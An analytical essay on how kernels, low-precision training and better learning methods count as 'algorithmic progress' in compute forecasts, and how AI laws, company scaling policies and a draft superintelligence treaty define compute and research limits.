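The first three rows are correct. The fourth omits throughput, the fifth counts it twice, and the last counts both throughput and better chips twice. After four years, counting throughput twice overstates effective compute by a factor of about five, and omitting throughput understates it by the same factor. The two forecasts therefore differ by a factor of 26, although both use accurate yearly rates.

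The error in dates is smaller. If a new ability required 3,700 times today's effective compute, the correct forecast would put it four years away. A forecast that counted throughput twice would be about eight months too early, and one that omitted throughput would be about a year too late.

Throughput growth of 1.5 times a year is also near the top of the measured range. If throughput grew 15% a year, counting that growth twice would overstate effective compute by a factor of 1.75 after four years. At the speedrun's 5% a year, the factor would be only about 1.2. For a well-tuned training setup, this error is smaller than the uncertainty in operation efficiency. Double counting matters more in forecasts that start from prices, because prices can also reflect chips and profit margins.

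### Money, chips or operations

The right measure depends on what limits the developer. A company with a fixed budget benefits from everything that lowers its costs, including cheaper chips. At the rates in the example, its effective compute would grow 3.9-fold a year on the same budget, or about 230-fold in four years. This is the relevant rate for predicting when a smaller company could afford to match today's leading models. Amodei made this kind of comparison between DeepSeek and its American competitors.

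If the developer cannot get more chips, for example because of export controls or a shortage, falling prices do not help. Its effective compute grows 3-fold a year, or 81-fold in four years, through better learning methods and higher throughput. Tadepalli's intelligence explosion is an example of this case, at least in its early stages.

If a developer is limited to a fixed number of operations, faster kernels only let it finish sooner. Only better learning methods increase what it can achieve, so its effective compute doubles each year and grows 16-fold in four years. Ho and colleagues' rate is meant for this case, but part of it may come from training runs getting larger, and that growth would stop under such a limit.

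The fixed-chip projection is the riskiest of the three to extend. It assumes that throughput rises fivefold in four years on the same hardware, which would bring a typical team using H100s to the limit of its chips.

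## Which meaning laws and proposed research limits use

Lawmakers have to choose whether a rule applies to training runs above a certain number of operations, training runs above a certain cost, or models above a certain level of capability. A faster kernel affects each differently. Most laws passed so far set their thresholds in operations. Proposals to restrict AI research are harder to interpret because they have to describe a kind of work instead of setting a number.

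### Laws that count operations

The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, a model is in this group when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training measured in floating point operations" exceeds 10^25. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is above this threshold, and Olmo 3, trained with about 10^24, is well below it.

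The Act's definition of a floating-point operation doesn't mention the length of the numbers, so a 4-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one. Read literally, it also leaves out arithmetic on integers. American laws usually include integer arithmetic by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give developers two ways to estimate the total number of operations. One works from the model's design, like the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The other multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the average utilisation. This second method uses utilisation and number format only to work out how many operations were performed. The example run on H100s took 702,000 chip-hours in 16 bits at 40% utilisation, or 468,000 in 8 bits at 30%, and both give 10^24 operations. A developer who mistakenly used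 the 16-bit peak speed for the 8-bit run would report half the true number.

A developer can therefore train an equally capable model below the threshold by halving the operations needed, but not by doubling throughput. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold in response to "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", so its drafters recognised both kinds of progress. They are different reasons for a change, because better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 operations more capable, whereas better hardware lets more developers afford to train such a model without making it more capable.

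California's SB 53 (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which measures company size rather than training efficiency. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, also uses the 10^26 figure. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would have the Department of Energy test such systems and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for noncompliance.

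Regulators can also count the operations a data centre could perform. An earlier Senate bill, published on GovInfo, covers data centres with a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second. That maximum depends on the number format but not on how efficient the kernels are. About 101,000 H100s would reach it in 16-bit arithmetic, and half as many would in 8-bit.

### Laws that count dollars

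California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set thresholds in both operations and dollars. At first it would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, calculated from average cloud prices at the start of training.

Under the second condition, systems work (research on kernels, compilers, number formats and the division of work among chips) could have changed whether the bill applied. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations on H100s in 16 bits cost about $140 million, so the bill would have applied. If the developer had switched to 8 bits and got the same speedup as in the earlier example, the cost would have fallen to $94 million and the bill would not have applied, even though the model would have been about as capable and taken just as many operations.

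New York's RAISE Act had the same two conditions when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It also covered models distilled from a covered model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. At the prices above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the main threshold. The lower limit makes sense because much of a distilled model's capability comes from the operations used to train the larger model.

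Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and replaced the training-cost test with a test of $500 million in revenue. A threshold on training cost in dollars goes out of date faster than one in operations, because it is affected by improvements in kernels and chips as well as in learning methods.

### Effective compute in company policies

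AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for them after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed in its 2024 framework to test after every sixfold increase.

Anthropic's definition of effective compute included improvements in training techniques, and the company proposed tracking it through measures such as loss. This is algorithmic progress in the first sense, learning per operation. A kernel that made training twice as fast would not have triggered a test by itself. If the company had used the saved time to run twice as many training operations, the extra operations would have counted, and the next test would have come sooner.

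Anthropic's 2023 policy also called for tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Its 2024 revision kept the factor of four and lengthened the testing interval to six months. OpenAI dropped its doubling rule in 2025 and tied testing to the systems it planned to deploy. This avoids having to choose a benchmark for the efficiency factor, but it leaves a company with no fixed point during a long training run when it must test the model.

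### Hardware or algorithm?

Pilz and colleagues, writing about policy, separated hardware price performance from algorithmic efficiency. Their paper shows that systems work is hard to assign to either category.

They classify shorter number formats as hardware and say that chips' support for them has increased price performance by up to ten times. That is reasonable for the circuits, but it leaves out the work of learning to train with these formats, such as DeepSeek's methods for controlling rounding errors.

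Kernels are harder to classify. Pilz and colleagues describe algorithmic efficiency as determining the "computational resources required to execute a given algorithm", which seems to include FlashAttention because it executes a given algorithm in less chip time. But in their equations, algorithmic efficiency converts a budget of operations into performance, so the classification depends on which operations the budget counts. If it counts operations performed, FlashAttention belongs to hardware price performance because it delivers more of them per dollar. If it counts the chips' peak operations, FlashAttention belongs to algorithmic efficiency because it gets a better model from the same budget.

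Their combined measure, compute investment efficiency, makes this unimportant. They introduced it partly to capture advances that depend on both hardware and software, and they base most of their policy conclusions on it. For example, they warn that if developers paused because their models had become too dangerous, falling costs would gradually let more people train such models. A long pause might then require global coordination and strict oversight of computing. They also suggest that governments may need ways to impose moratoria on specific areas of research. They do not name the areas, but their concern about falling costs applies equally to a faster kernel and a better optimiser.

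### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, contains a draft treaty that shows what such restrictions might look like. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training, tracks chips and restricts research.

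The draft sets its training limits in operations. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. It also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. It counts operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or as "the total operations (in the format used), whichever is higher". If equivalence scales with the number of bits, a run of 10^24 4-bit operations could count as 2.5 × 10^23 by the first method and 10^24 by the second. The higher figure applies, so developers would not lower their count by using shorter numbers.

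The draft's chip limits use peak speed. It requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. To compare chips, it weights their speeds by bit length, as US export controls do, but it doesn't apply this weighting when counting a run's operations.

This mismatch allows systems work to weaken the treaty. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, training in 8 bits at 50% utilisation, would take two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations, which they call somewhat impractical for people using undeclared chips. The bit-weighted rule allows about six GB200 GPUs in place of the 16 H100s. At the same utilisation, these would take about 25 months in 8 bits, or 13 months if all the arithmetic ran in 4 bits. A kernel that then raised utilisation to 75% would cut this to less than nine months. Neither change would affect the operation count or the number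 of chips that the treaty allows.

The limit on further training of existing models has a smaller margin. The 16 H100s would reach 10^23 operations in 73 days, even on the original assumptions.

### Does the treaty restrict kernels and 4-bit training?

Article VIII restricts improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". Which meaning of algorithmic progress the article uses depends on the wording of that quoted phrase.

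"Resources" could mean operations or chip time. The commentary suggests operations when it explains that some research must stop because capabilities could otherwise advance "even when holding the amount of training FLOP constant". A faster kernel does not advance capabilities with training FLOP held constant. But the commentary also aims to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", and warns about dangerous models that need only a few chips. Both concerns extend to kernels.

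"Dramatically" is a high standard, but the draft doesn't quantify it. FlashAttention cut training time by 43% on the small GPT-2 but by only 13% on BERT-large. For 4-bit training, the rough estimates given earlier were a gain of 1.8 at equal task scores and 1.1 at equal loss. An official could reasonably decide that none of these is dramatic. A series of such improvements might be, but Article VIII doesn't specify how to treat research that makes progress in small steps.

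Other provisions come closer to covering systems work:

- Training runs above 10^22 operations may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code. The draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models includes "parallelism strategies", ways of dividing training among chips, whose main purpose is to raise throughput. A new kernel would probably need approval too.
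- The treaty restricts research that undermines verification. One suggested safeguard is to limit how fast chips can read from memory, so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. FlashAttention moves about nine times less data than standard attention, so a kernel of that kind could make such a limit less effective.
- Inspectors may also restrict the precision of a chip's arithmetic to distinguish AI from other work. Depending on where they set the limit, this could prevent 4-bit training whether or not research on it was legal.
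- Article VIII separately restricts methods for training across scattered machines outside monitored facilities, even if they save no operations or chip-hours.

The draft also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, so exempting kernels entirely would be awkward. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips handle in hardware much of the number scaling that DeepSeek did in software. Under a treaty that exempted systems work, an engineer could legally write the software version but might need permission to build the same function into a chip.

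Scher and colleagues justify restrictions on research with Ho and colleagues' finding that the operations needed for a given capability fall about threefold each year. They conclude that the size of the clusters inspectors must monitor would also fall threefold. This is true only if throughput stays the same. If throughput doubled in the same year, inspectors would have to look for clusters a sixth of the size.

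### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The main American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

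*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. One test is whether it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and another is whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gives no threshold in operations or dollars, even for the pause on training advanced models. On an ordinary reading, an engineer who published a faster attention kernel would not have developed a superintelligent system. A company that trained an advanced model during the pause would break the law whether or not it used the kernel.

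Efficiency could still matter because the definition also covers systems that "can easily be modified" to reach human-level performance. Suppose an existing model would need another 10^23 operations of training to qualify. On H100s in 16 bits at 40% utilisation, that would take about 70,000 chip-hours and cost $140,000. Doubling throughput would halve both figures, as would a learning method that needed half as many operations. Either kind of progress could therefore bring an unchanged model under the ban if "easily" means cheaply, though neither would matter much if it refers to the skill required.

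The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first of six such traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

This provision applies to AI systems that do research, and it treats kernels and learning methods alike. An agent can accelerate AI research by writing faster kernels, which let experiments finish sooner, or by discovering better optimisers. The provision does not cover a human engineer who writes the same kernels by hand.

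The proposed ban leaves open how much a model must accelerate research to be covered. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was being used in research. The magazine says people could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier. It argues that the ban would already apply to leading models, since the sponsors themselves say today's AI can automate research.

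Casar has also called for a shorter bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Reason points out that the existing bill uses this term once and never defines it. Whoever drafts the shorter bill would have to decide whether an AI that only makes its own training cheaper has improved itself.

### The case for counting systems work

The argument for including kernels and number formats in a research limit rests on the limit's purpose, which is to slow the growth of what people can build. A covert group with a fixed number of chips can train the same model in half the time if researchers either halve the operations needed or double throughput. The same holds for a group with a fixed budget. By this argument, the law should treat the two kinds of research equally because their results are equal.

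The purpose may be narrower than this. In the draft treaty, research limits partly serve to keep the cap on operations meaningful. On this view, a limit on learning methods protects the cap but a limit on kernels does not, because a faster kernel only lets a developer who trains openly and stops at 10^24 operations finish sooner, without getting a better model.

The assumption that chips or money are scarce is stronger. It describes the groups of most concern under a treaty, since they would have to avoid monitored data centres. But a group with few chips and poor software has the most to gain from kernels that are already public, which a ban on new research would not take away. Such a group could get most of Byrnes's illustrative 20-fold gain over a hasty first version by copying good existing code.

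The two gains are equal for a single doubling, if that doubling is possible. A group using H100s in 8 bits at 50% utilisation could double its throughput only by reaching the chips' peak speed, which nobody does in practice. The two kinds of knowledge also differ in how long they last, since a better optimiser works on any chip, while engineers usually have to rewrite a fast kernel for the next generation of chips.

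Even if the gains were equal, they would not necessarily justify equal restrictions, because restricting one kind of research may do more harm to other work than restricting another would.

### The case against

Opponents of counting systems work as algorithmic progress can cite Byrnes's argument that throughput has a ceiling, about five times the current level for a typical team using H100s. They can add that a treaty meant to last for decades should concentrate on savings in operations, which have no known limit. If better learning methods cut the operations needed threefold a year, they would match that factor of five in about 18 months.

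The draft treaty also restricts research on better chips, which weakens much of the usual objection that new chips keep raising the ceiling. But even a limited gain can undermine a safeguard that depends on a narrow margin. A gain of only threefold is enough to cut the time an unmonitored cluster needs from 25 months to less than nine.

The second premise is that systems work benefits all kinds of computing. Compilers and matrix-multiplication kernels also speed up weather models and drug discovery, which the treaty would encourage. Faster attention makes existing chatbots cheaper to run, which the treaty would allow. Limits on systems work would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments could keep track of many of them. Relevant hardware companies employ about a million people, although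 only a small share do relevant research. Kernel and compiler engineers work in both groups and at many other companies.

This premise is much weaker for the techniques at issue. A method for training language models in 4-bit precision, for example, has few uses outside AI. The draft treaty would also sacrifice the same kind of benefit elsewhere, since more efficient AI chips would make permitted services cheaper too. Lawmakers could exempt general-purpose tools and still restrict research aimed at training large models.

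Finally, opponents can point out that systems work leaves operation counts unchanged. A model trained with 10^24 operations is about as capable whether the run took a month or a year, so faster training doesn't change how capable a model a cap allows. That is correct for runs that inspectors know about. For hidden runs, inspectors have to estimate the number of operations from the chips that might be missing, and that estimate depends on throughput.

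The case against is therefore persuasive for general compilers and for work in monitored data centres, but weak for techniques that let a small, hidden cluster do much more. This suggests that lawmakers should ask where a technique would be useful as well as how much it saves.

### Three draft definitions

A legislator could write each meaning into a research limit. The following definitions all concern the training of general-purpose models to a given level of capability:

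- **Operations only:** research that reduces the number of operations needed by at least a quarter.
- **Chip-hours on a fixed chip:** research that reduces the chip-hours needed on an H100 by at least a quarter.
- **Any fall in cost:** research that reduces the money needed.

All three cover an optimiser that halves the number of training steps. They differ on less straightforward research.

| Research | Operations only | Chip-hours on an H100 | Any fall in cost |
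|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate attention that saves operations but runs no faster | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| A faster attention kernel | Missed | Covered if the gain is large on the test model | Covered |
| A 4-bit training recipe | Missed | Missed, since the H100 lacks fast 4-bit circuits | Covered |
| A cheaper cooling system for data centres | Left out | Left out | Wrongly covered |
| Training across scattered clusters, using 20% more operations | Missed | Missed | Covered only if the scattered chips are cheap enough |

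Counting only operations suits a treaty that caps operations. Approximate attention would let a developer train a better model under the same cap, even if the run took just as long, and only this definition covers it. But the definition would leave anyone free to develop kernels and 4-bit recipes, including those that help hidden clusters. Weighting operations by bit length would cover 4-bit recipes but not kernels.

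A definition that counts chip-hours includes the kernel, but only on some tests. FlashAttention would meet the one-quarter threshold on the small GPT-2 but not on BERT-large. The choice of chip matters even more. The 4-bit recipe might save 44% of the chip-hours on a GB200 at equal task scores, so switching the reference chip to a GB200 could make the same research illegal. This definition could also cover a general compiler upgrade written for weather forecasting if it sped up AI training enough.

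The cost definition misses the least research, but it covers far too much. Pilz and colleagues list power and cooling among the factors that improve price performance, so a limit based on cost could restrict research by engineers who have never worked on AI. Cheaper ways of building power stations or financing data centres might also qualify. Without a minimum saving, almost any improvement in computing would count.

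None of the three reliably covers training across scattered clusters. The method makes training less efficient, but it is dangerous because it could hide a large run from inspectors. The draft treaty needs a separate clause for it, and a similar clause could deal with the most worrying systems work. Lawmakers could define the general restriction by operations, then also restrict research that substantially increases the useful operations an unmonitored cluster can perform. A compiler upgrade that helps only in large data centres would then be legal. FlashAttention would be a hard case, because the same code runs on eight GPUs and on thousands.
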